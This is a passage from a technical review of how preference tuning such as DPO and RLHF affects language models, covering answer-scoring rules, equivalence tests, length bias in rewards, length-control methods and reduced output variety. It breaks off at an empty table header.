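Yuan almost reported a collapse in extraction that had not happened, because the scorer required answers to match the key exactly. At margin 3, only 61.6 per cent of answers did so, but accepting "1" for "Item 1" raised the score to 98.8 per cent. In one run, 72 of the 160 answers failed the strict test, and 69 of those differed from the key only in how they wrote the section. This difference in format affected 37 per cent of answers at margin 3 (3 to 77 per cent across runs) and fell to 9 per cent by the end.

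For section names, the tolerant rule compares only the number and any letter that follows it, so "7A" matches "Item 7A" but not "Item 7". The stock symbol and date must still be correct. Yuan wrote the rule after noticing the problem in a pilot run and finalized it before the main experiment.

Whether the shift matters depends on who or what reads the answer. A person would accept "1", but software that looks up "Item 1" might fail. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a study of text compression for language models, Phi-3.5-mini scored 75 per cent on GSM8K under a tolerant scoring rule and 37 per cent under a strict one, before any compression. The paper notes that keeping to a format is part of following instructions. The tolerant score therefore measures arithmetic better, and the gap between the scores is evidence of how well the model keeps to the format.

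Tolerant rules also cause scoring errors. A common rule for GSM8K takes the last number in the reply as the answer. In one example from *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), the model correctly answered 91, but the scorer extracted 10 because that number came last.

*vSkipper* (2026), which tests a way to speed up models by skipping some of their layers, shows how far two scoring rules can disagree. The modified model sometimes added "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, and the tolerant rule took 95 as the answer. The original model often wrote its answer in a form the strict rule rejected, such as with a dollar sign before the number. The modified model scored 5.5 points below the original under the tolerant rule and 5.3 points above it under the strict rule. The researchers decided to score both models with the strict rule whenever it could find an answer and the tolerant rule otherwise.

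A mixed rule of this kind is sensible but can still fail. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that the last number in a reply may be an intermediate result. In that study, one compression method did better than another under strict scoring, but under tolerant scoring their totals were nearly equal, at 816 and 818 problems solved.

A person or another language model can also judge the answers. *GEMS* (2026) manually checked every answer that its program marked wrong, and separated extraction bugs from cut-off replies and real calculation errors. Checking only these answers can raise a score but never lower it. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore had a language model review every answer in the tasks it judged, and reported the strict and judged scores separately. It also measured the judge's errors against human decisions.

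Strict scoring can hide a loss as well as invent one. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), training reduced the answers that one Qwen model lost to format errors from 38.8 to 0.6 per cent on CSQA, a test of common sense. The researchers estimated the remaining gain as follows:

reasoning gain = total gain − (format losses before − format losses after)

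Suppose training removes 38 points of format losses but the strict score rises by only 30. The formula then gives a reasoning gain of 30 − 38 = −8 points, which is a decline in reasoning despite the large rise in the strict score.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "preserved"

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that finding no difference between two models in a small test is not evidence that they are equivalent. An equivalence test has to rule out any difference larger than a bound chosen in advance.

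Yuan used the standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), with a bound of 5 points. One test tries to rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and the other tries to rule out a gain of that size, each with a 5 per cent risk of error. Both succeed only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. For eight training runs, the interval is

mean change ± 1.895 × s/√8

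where s is the standard deviation of the changes across runs. For extraction, the mean was −0.55 and s was 2.28, which gives an interval from about −2.1 to +1.0. This supports the claim that DPO preserved extraction to within 5 points.

If Yuan had made only two runs and found the same mean and spread, the multiplier would have been 6.31 and the interval would have extended from about −10.7 to +9.6 points. An ordinary test would have shown no significant difference, even though the data would have been compatible with a loss of ten points.

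*MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on Spider, a test of writing database queries, with eight seeds for each. The average difference was only 0.30 points and was not significant (p = 0.77), but the results varied too much to show that the methods were equivalent within 2 points. In *NOLLI* (2026), by contrast, four models showed detectable differences between Korean and English puzzles, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all were equivalent within the chosen bound of 10.

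Yuan calculated a second interval by resampling the 160 questions, because repeating the training shows how much runs vary but doesn't add new questions. To pass, a task needed both intervals to fit within the bound and at least seven of the eight runs to change by 5 points or less. Tool calls narrowly failed because their interval across questions was −5.31 to −1.95, though their interval across runs was −4.56 to −2.47. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is probably real, but the interval across questions doesn't rule out a loss slightly above 5 points. For routing, both intervals were far below −5.

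Yuan chose the 5-point bound by personal judgement, and it equals 8 of the 160 answers. A business that relies on tool calls might not accept one extra failure in 20, and would then need a tighter bound and probably more questions.

Yuan wrote down the analysis plan before running six of the eight seeds. In those six runs alone, the average changes were −0.21, −3.33 and −32.50 points, and the verdicts were the same. This makes it less likely that the plan was fitted to the results, although outsiders can't verify its date because Yuan first published the files on 18 October 2026.

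### Why routing may have suffered most

Yuan suggests that a task loses more accuracy when its answers are less like the long analyses rewarded in the preference data. Routing fits this explanation, since its answers are single labels and it was the worst affected task in every run. But extraction also needs short answers, and its accuracy did not fall even though it had no preference pairs of its own. Tool calls lost accuracy despite having 171 pairs.

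Familiar material may have helped preserve accuracy on extraction, since at least 81 of the task's 160 questions involved the same company and section as a document used to create the preference data. Extraction may also be more robust than routing because the model can copy details from a passage, while routing requires a judgement about categories the developer defined. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

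The damage occurred even though the probability of the chosen answers stayed nearly level. At least 96 per cent of the growth in the margin came from rejected answers becoming less likely. No run left out the retention term, so it is unknown whether the term reduced the routing loss. It may even have made the routing loss worse, because it also trains the model to write long analyses.

These results come from one researcher and one small model, and the training changed only 0.034 per cent of the model's parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote the long answers, then removed facts and shortened the text to make the rejected versions. The pairs therefore mix a preference for length with a preference for factual detail. Preferred and rejected answers are also rarely so easy to tell apart when the preferences come from real people.

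### Arithmetic after preference tuning

Other studies of preference tuning have found both losses and gains on GSM8K. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy from 44.3 per cent after SFT to 35.4 per cent, slightly below the base model's 36.3, while Llama 3.2 1B lost less than a point. In the layer-skipping study, the two scoring rules gave accuracies for the same answers that differed by more than Qwen's nine-point fall, so a single accuracy figure can't show how much of that fall came from worse arithmetic.

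*FocalPO* (2025) used a public leaderboard's scoring code and found that DPO raised the average over six tests but lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU. *SimPO* (2024) also found small losses on MMLU, alongside gains in common sense and truthfulness. *LSC-DPO* (2026) tested a modified form of DPO on two model families and found no loss on GSM8K relative to SFT in either.

The preference data can explain some of this disagreement. *Forward versus Backward* (2026) trained a model on pairs of arithmetic solutions and raised its GSM8K accuracy by 3.5 points to 86.6 per cent. The same training made the model worse at checking its work. It flagged 44.7 per cent of its own errors, down from 67.8 per cent.

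*Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) scored answers by exact match in three families of models with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO on randomly chosen pairs of right and wrong solutions slightly raised scores on GSM8K but lowered them by 0.8 to 1.1 points on MATH, another mathematics test. The researchers suggest that the pairs were misleading, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a mostly sound solution can end with a small mistake.

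The effect of DPO also depends on the starting model. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), DPO restored much of the GSM8K accuracy that two versions of a statistics model had lost during SFT. It slightly lowered the score of a third version, whose abilities were more balanced after SFT.

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) provide a contrast in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, although their result concerns SFT. They trained three models to answer survey questions about personal values with a single digit, and lowered the ratings for one value at a time. They then scored GSM8K answers as correct if the final number was right, whatever its format. Averaged over ten tuned versions of each model, accuracy fell from 80.4 to 80.3 per cent for Falcon3 7B, from 77.8 to 75.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 88.6 to 87.2 for Qwen3 8B. MMLU fell by between 1.3 and 2.3 points.

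Missing format markers can't explain these small drops on GSM8K, because the scorer didn't require any. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether training on single digits made the models worse at putting answers in the required format. One of the ten versions could also have dropped more than the averages show.

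## Training experiments on answer length

Longer answers are one of the best-documented style changes after preference tuning, and they can lower accuracy when a scorer limits length. Several groups have run controlled training experiments to find out why answers grow. Their results suggest that both the preference data and the way DPO calculates its reward contribute, and they show that much of the extra length is avoidable.

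### Two routes to longer answers

Preference data slightly favour long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested a rule that always picks the longer answer in a pair. The rule agreed with the preference labels on 56, 60 and 63 per cent of pairs in three datasets.

Language models used as judges can favour length more strongly. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, cite earlier comparisons of 13-billion-parameter models with an OpenAI model. In those comparisons, a model's win rate (the share of comparisons it won) correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in its answers. Better models may also write fuller answers, so this correlation doesn't prove that the judge was biased.

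Reward models can exaggerate a small bias in their training data. In the dataset where the longer answer won only 56 per cent of the time, Singhal and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.72 between their reward model's scores and length among answers to the same prompt. They traced this to training, during which the model scored the two answers almost equally in most pairs and became confident mostly on pairs where length predicted the label. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually given the longer answer the higher score.

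DPO's implicit reward depends on length in another way, because it is a sum over tokens:

β ln [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = β Σ_t ln [π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the answer's t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. Suppose tuning has made every token of two answers 0.05 nats more likely than under the reference model. The total increase is 2.5 nats for an answer of 50 tokens and 10 nats for one of 200. With β = 0.1, their rewards are 0.25 and 1.0, although the change per token is the same. The margin is +0.75 and the loss is 0.39 if the long answer is the chosen one, compared with −0.75 and 1.14 if the short answer is chosen.

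Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, say that DPO overestimates the reward for the pair with the long chosen answer and underestimates it for the other. They argue that overestimated pairs then contribute more to training, which makes the model verbose. The gradient formula supports only part of this argument. It gives the overestimated pair less weight, with σ(−m) at 0.32 compared with 0.68 for the other pair, but a long chosen answer has more tokens for each training step to make more likely.

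The sum magnifies changes in long answers, but it doesn't always favour them. If tuning had made every token 0.05 nats less likely, the long answer would have had the lower reward.

### Rewarding length alone

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's improvement came from length, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model. They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies.

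They sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after RLHF within each group. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift towards longer answers. They also ran RLHF with the reward model replaced by a formula that used only length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length L, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD.

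| Dataset | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | RLHF's win rate against SFT | Length-only reward's win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2 per cent for WebGPT is uncertain because few SFT answers were as long as the RLHF ones. With a stronger KL penalty, the answer lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15 per cent. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

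Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's advantage over SFT. This is strong evidence that a higher win rate doesn't prove the language model learned anything about quality from the reward model. The result doesn't show that the judges, simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, simply preferred longer text. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, about half the ordinary RLHF model's average. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight SFT answers, the average rose to 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48 per cent.

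Removing the KL penalty lengthened the length-only model's answers on RLCD from 98 to 163 tokens and cut its win rate from 64 to 51 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty stopped the model from adding length in easy ways, such as repetition, and so pushed it towards more descriptive answers.

Researchers also tried to limit length during reinforcement learning by tripling the KL penalty, subtracting a length penalty, rescaling rewards or discarding long answers. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward. In the rest, answers were still longer than the SFT model's, and judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF in only 41 to 49 per cent of comparisons. These methods did not remove the cause of the longer answers, which was the reward model's preference for length.

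### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval 2, a common test of chat models, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a fixed baseline. A developer can raise the model's raw win rate by making its answers longer, a weakness shared by other tests that rely on a model judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction for answer length.

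As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, using the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(a + b·d + c)

Here a depends on the model, d is the difference in length and c depends on the instruction. Setting d to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a total of about 0.4 inside the brackets. If the length term b·d accounts for all of this, the length-controlled win rate is 50 per cent, and the model's apparent lead came from length.

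*RainbowPO* reports that the correction raises the rank correlation between the ranking of models and Chatbot Arena votes from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena voters may also like long answers, so this agreement is not independent proof that the correction isolates quality.

The regression data also never contain the same answer at two lengths. If a model's longer answers win because they include a step the shorter answers leave out, the correction may remove some of the credit for that step. It may also fail to remove the effect of other features judges like, such as headings and lists.

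### DPO on nearly balanced data

Park and colleagues showed that DPO can lengthen answers far more than the preference data seem to warrant. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on human preferences from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and from TL;DR, a set of short summaries of Reddit posts.

Preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in HH and 37.9 versus 35.2 in TL;DR. After DPO, answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything the model had seen in training. On HH, answers reached nearly twice the SFT model's length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. A smaller β led to longer answers.

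To counter this, the researchers subtracted α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens, and derived the matching DPO loss:

L = −ln σ(m + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

The added terms make the margin depend on the difference in length from the start of training. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the margin, which lowers the pair's initial weight in training from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

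This method, often called R-DPO, brought answers close to the SFT model's length. With GPT-4 as the judge and β unchanged, it slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. When the researchers compared runs with equal average lengths, R-DPO with a small β had a win rate about 20 per cent higher on HH and 15 per cent higher on TL;DR than ordinary DPO with β = 0.5. Part of that advantage comes from the smaller β, which constrained the model less as it learned from the preferences. In ordinary DPO, a smaller β also made answers much longer.

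In one printed example, the user asks whether anyone can drive a rental van. The SFT model answered "No." The DPO model wrote a long paragraph that suggested buying the driver's manual online and praised renting for saving plastic packaging. R-DPO, which controls for length, produced a much shorter reply without this padding, and GPT-4 favoured it. However, the reply stated twice that drivers need 2.5 years' experience, a rule the model appears to have invented.

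Park and colleagues attribute the growth in answer length to a failure of the implicit reward on unfamiliar text. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward on the model's own answers.

Some of that contrast follows from how implicit reward is calculated. When a tuned model samples an answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Its longer answers will therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if tuning taught it nothing about length. The expected log-ratio can be negative for answers written by others. The correlation is compatible with the researchers' explanation but is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

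### Changing how DPO counts tokens

R-DPO keeps the sum over tokens and adds a penalty. Three other methods change the sum itself.

*SimPO* uses the average log-probability per token, (β/|y|) ln π(y|x), as its reward. It uses no reference model and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. The researchers report that without the division by length, the model wrote longer but worse answers.

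SamPO, the method from Lu and colleagues, keeps DPO's comparison with a reference model but counts the same number of tokens from each answer. If the answers have 200 and 50 tokens, it draws 50 at random from the longer one. In the earlier example, both answers would have a reward of about 0.25, and the false margin of 0.75 would disappear. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens and rescaling by the pair's average length. On the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 SFT model, this variant gave shorter answers than SamPO (283 tokens against 339) but a lower length-controlled win rate (14.5 per cent against 17.6).

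*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced LD-DPO, which counts every token up to the length of the shorter answer in full and gives later tokens a weight α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and the weighting applies to both the tuned and the reference model, the 200-token answer in the example counts as 125 tokens, and the false margin falls by half, to about 0.38.

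Liu and colleagues argue that DPO favours changing long answers because their probabilities are tiny. They rely on the same gradient calculation as Yan and colleagues, which exaggerates such imbalances, so the case for LD-DPO depends on its experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback with each method. Three were base models that they had first put through SFT, and three were released assistants, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much each method changed the length of AlpacaEval 2 answers from the starting model, and the average length-controlled win rate across the six models.

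| Method | Change in length | Average length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 19.7% |
| DPO | +8% to +41% | 21.8% |
| SimPO | +4% to +16% | 21.7% |
| SamPO | +7% to +20% | 23.0% |
| R-DPO | −10% to +2% | 22.5% |
| LD-DPO | −14% to −1% | 25.4% |

LD-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's in all six cases. Liu and colleagues describe them as 10 to 40 per cent shorter than DPO's. The reduction was 8 to 39 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 but only 6 to 24 per cent on MT-Bench, an 80-question test.

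The comparison favours LD-DPO because the researchers tried ten values of α and chose the best for each model, but they list only one fixed setting for each of the other length-control methods. R-DPO controlled length almost as well, so LD-DPO's clearest advantage is its win rate, which the extra tuning would also help most.

In an ablation on Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO's treatment of long rejected answers evidently affected output length as much as its treatment of long chosen ones. DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. Reducing the weight of extra tokens cut the average to 352 when applied only to chosen answers, 351 when applied only to rejected answers, and 308 when applied to both. These results cast doubt on the common explanation that DPO makes models verbose mainly by teaching them to imitate long chosen answers.

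Results for the same assistant also differ widely between studies. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers by 21 per cent, while Lu and colleagues, also using UltraFeedback, found almost no change (421 tokens before and 422 after). In the *SimPO* experiments, which used pairs of the model's own answers ranked by a reward model, DPO shortened its answers by 3 per cent and SimPO by 4 per cent. But SimPO lengthened the answers of another assistant, Gemma 2 9B, by 17 per cent. A single study can't establish how much a method lengthens answers in general, because the data, training settings and sampling settings all affect length.

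### Are longer answers simply better?

People may prefer a longer answer because it contains a needed step, example or warning. The LD-DPO experiments partly support this. Llama 3 8B Instruct did best with α = 0.5 and worse when the extra tokens were ignored completely (α = 0), so the later part of a long answer carried some useful information about what people wanted.

Some of DPO's gain also remains after a statistical correction for answer length. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with Tulu 2, DPO made answers 42 per cent longer and raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 5.1 to 10.7 per cent. The length-controlled win rate rose almost as much, from 10.0 to 15.0 per cent. If the correction is sound, most of this improvement didn't depend on the added length.

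The objection can't explain why shorter answers so often do as well or better after a change in training. SamPO reduced the Tulu 2 model's answers from 372 tokens to 339 and raised its length-controlled win rate by another 2.6 points. Park and colleagues' comparison at equal length is also evidence against the objection, as is Singhal's finding that choosing the longest of eight SFT answers brought no significant gain on two of the three datasets. That test is informative because the answers came from one model and the researchers selected them by length alone.

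Nearly all of these results depend on model judges. Lu and colleagues also had a team of 30 people mark a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play tasks as acceptable or incorrect. The average share of acceptable answers was 70 per cent after SFT, 72 per cent after DPO and 78 per cent after SamPO. This is evidence that SamPO improves answer quality, but they don't report the answers' lengths, so we can't tell whether length affected the ratings.

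A more direct test would show a judge or reward model the same content at different lengths. Kim, Oh and Lee take this approach in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (2026). They generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity, and add them to the reward model's training data. They still describe reward models as often favouring longer responses, so the problem has persisted since Singhal and colleagues found it in early RLHF models.

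### When preference tuning shortens answers

In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues reversed the growth in length by changing only the preference data. They removed pairs from the Stack dataset until preferred answers were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by similar amounts. The scores of a reward model trained on the remaining pairs had almost no correlation with length. RLHF with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model and 257 for ordinary RLHF. Judges preferred these answers to ordinary RLHF's in 57 per cent of comparisons.

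Balancing did much less for the other datasets. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, and answers grew from 59 tokens to 82. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences correctly only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Balancing seems to work when the data contain another feature that a reward model can easily learn. Upvotes on technical answers may depend strongly enough on correctness or clarity for a reward model to learn from them, but the WebGPT reward model had little left to learn from once length no longer helped.

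How much answers lengthen also depends on the starting model. An assistant that already writes long answers has less room to lengthen them, and Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 8B Instruct kept its answer length under DPO because Meta had already trained it extensively. The newer assistants tested in CapTrack wrote slightly shorter answers after DPO. Park and colleagues measured the doubling in a small model with one round of SFT, so current assistants won't necessarily show a similar increase.

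Training can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues applied SimPO to Pythia 2.8B on the HH dialogues, the average answer fell to about 15 tokens, compared with 250 after DPO. The SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" where the preferred reply in the data promised to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's in 79 per cent of comparisons, so a model judge doesn't always reward length. On TL;DR, where a summary has to contain specific facts, SimPO's very short answers won only 33 per cent.

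Length differences in the data can also damage skills. Lu and colleagues trained the Tulu 2 model with DPO on 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the chosen answer was always the shorter one. Its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell from 37 to 6 per cent, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 41 to 35 per cent. Training on an equal number of pairs with longer chosen answers caused no such loss. When SamPO replaced DPO, the model trained on the same short-answer pairs scored 34 per cent on IFEval and 42 per cent on GSM8K. Most of the damage therefore came from how DPO added up the tokens.

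## Measurements of predictability and variety

Preference tuning can make a model more predictable without changing the length of its answers. If a hundred people ask a tuned model for a story, they may get a hundred versions of one plot. Discussions of predictability cover at least four different properties, each with its own measure:

| Property | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| The model is nearly sure of each next token | Entropy of its probabilities as it writes |
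| Repeated answers to one prompt are alike | Average difference between pairs of answers |
| The model predicts ordinary text poorly | Perplexity on text that people wrote |
| Its confidence doesn't match its accuracy | Calibration error |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ_t ln π(y_t|y_<t)]

A model that gives every token of a news report a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that report. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To measure calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90 per cent confidence, and gets 75 right, the error is 0.15.

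A model's average entropy per token doesn't always match the variety of its answers. Suppose a model has memorized two long jokes and outputs one at random. Nearly every token after the first few is predictable, so the average entropy is very low, yet half of all pairs of answers differ completely. Another model might word the same joke differently each time, which gives high entropy but little variety in meaning.

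### How many next tokens are plausible?

Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, turned entropy into a number of choices. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy, in nats, of the model's answers to a prompt and N is their length in tokens. A model with a branching factor of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as one that picks each token with a fair five-sided die. The entropy of long answers is impossible to calculate exactly, so Yang and Holtzman sampled 50 answers to each prompt and used their average negative log-probability per token, which comes close to the average entropy when answers are long.

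The study compared base models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families with the assistants Meta tuned from them. For Llama 3 70B, the branching factor was about 12 before tuning and about 1.2 after it. Over ten tokens, that is the difference between about 62 billion equally likely continuations and about six. Tuning changed the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

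The tenfold gap depends on the sampling settings. It appeared at temperature 1, with sampling limited to the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU at temperature 0.6, the base model's factor was 1.31 and the tuned model's 1.28. Over 200 tokens, even this small gap multiplies the effective number of answers by about 100. But a user who samples from a base model at a low temperature will see a much smaller difference than the figures of 12 and 1.2 suggest.

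Branching factors usually fell as an answer went on, in base and tuned models alike. Yang and Holtzman suggest that tuning mostly teaches a model to open in a certain style, with a word such as "Sure", and that the base model already had predictable ways to continue from there. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, with the tuned 8B model supplying a single word wherever the base model had low confidence in its next word. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor then fell faster than when the base model continued from its own words, which shows that the base model did have predictable continuations available. The test is weaker evidence that style alone is responsible, because the substituted words may also have affected the content of the answers.

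Meta's tuning also included supervised fine-tuning, and only the tuned models received prompts in a chat format, so preference tuning may account for only part of the drop.

### Predicting text that people wrote

The branching factor describes a model's own text, but pretraining teaches a model to predict text written by others. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with tuned versions at this task, using nine collections of text that included web pages, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with assistants. The tuned models predicted the text less well, with consistently higher perplexity.

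Tuning moves a model away from the distribution it learned in pretraining, so it is unsurprising that the model becomes worse at predicting web pages. The decline on assistant conversations is more surprising, because these conversations resemble the tuning data. But the decline is consistent with the theory of RLHF, since a model can receive high rewards while giving low probability to most of the answers people write.

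Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection. The tuned models still did worse, so a little ordinary training was not enough to restore the skill. More training might have restored it, since the tuned models started from a worse position.

Tuned models concentrated their probability on unusually few tokens only on their own text, where the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text by people, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. A tuned model can therefore have low entropy on its own text and high perplexity on text by people.

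Li and colleagues also looked for repetition across answers. They collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, sampling from a wider range of tokens for the tuned models so that the base and tuned answers had similar variety in short word sequences. Still, about a quarter of a tuned model's answers to a prompt shared a passage about a sentence long. For example, a tuned model's answers about how Python differs from JavaScript repeated several long phrases word for word in the same order, with more varied text in between. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline. Ordinary counts of distinct word sequences did not reveal the pattern because the text between the anchors varied enough to keep the count high.

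They argue that a model of fixed size must face some trade-off between writing long, coherent answers and predicting documents. To write such an answer, a model has to be able to predict what it will write later, while a good predictor of documents has to assign probability to every plausible continuation. This explains why a useful assistant would be able to predict its own output. It is less convincing as a claim about the limits of a single model, which could in principle write predictably in a chat and still predict a news story well. SFT may also account for part of the loss in predictive ability.

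### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on several tasks that require unpredictability. They compared the base models with Meta's own assistants and with three stages of Tülu 3, which started from the same base models. Comparing the Tülu stages can separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO.

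When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models favoured 7, much as text-davinci-002 had favoured 97. Their answers were at least about ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. Of the tuned models, the Tülu model with only SFT came closest to an even spread. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated a preference from pretraining.

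West and Potts got different results when they asked for ten random numbers at a time. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but only by avoiding repeats. A random sequence of ten numbers from 0 to 10 most often has three repeats, and has none only about once in 650 tries. For every tuned model, the most common result was a sequence with no repeats, while the base models came much closer to the random pattern.

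Each model played two games against a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. One game was rock-paper-scissors. In the other, the model hid in one of seven places and the program searched one. The scores below are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
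|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, complete | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

SFT and DPO both made the models easier to exploit. In hide and seek, SFT lowered scores by 45 to 52 points, and DPO lowered them by another 32 to 36. In rock-paper-scissors, DPO lowered scores about twice as much as SFT did. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed the scores by only a few points. The opponent was far better informed than any human player, so the scores measure how exploitable a model is and don't predict how well it would play against people. A developer who needs random moves can have the model call a random number generator.

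West and Potts had the 70B base model, Llama 3.1 Instruct and the complete Tülu 3 write four-line poems on everyday subjects. People compared the poems in pairs for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. For each of four subjects, the researchers then identified the best of 15 poems, five from each model, on each of these measures. The base model wrote the most original poem for all four subjects and the preferred poem for one, but never the most pleasant. Its winning poem about coffee described brain receptors and neurotransmitters, while the tuned models' coffee poems focused on aroma and morning.

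Across all the poems, preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. If the people who supply preference data have similar tastes, tuning will favour pleasant poems over original ones. The test is small, though. Counting only winners also favours a model with uneven output, because the model whose poems vary more is more likely to write the most original one, even if two models are equally original on average. The base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference, so a user who asks for only one poem would probably do better with a tuned model.

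### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that RLHF makes repeated answers to the same prompt much less varied than SFT does, although RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data. Later studies disagreed about which training stage reduces variety most. Some pointed to DPO in story writing, and others to SFT in reasoning.

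In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) suggest that the findings disagree because the stage that removes the most variety depends on the data used in earlier stages. They studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. All 13 have 7 billion parameters and share one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

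The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks that include summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. For variety in meaning, they used a separate network to convert each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) that places texts with similar meanings close together. Their main measure is

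D = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of answers

D is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 when they have little in common. Over the 15 tasks, D averaged 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
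|---|---|---|---|---|
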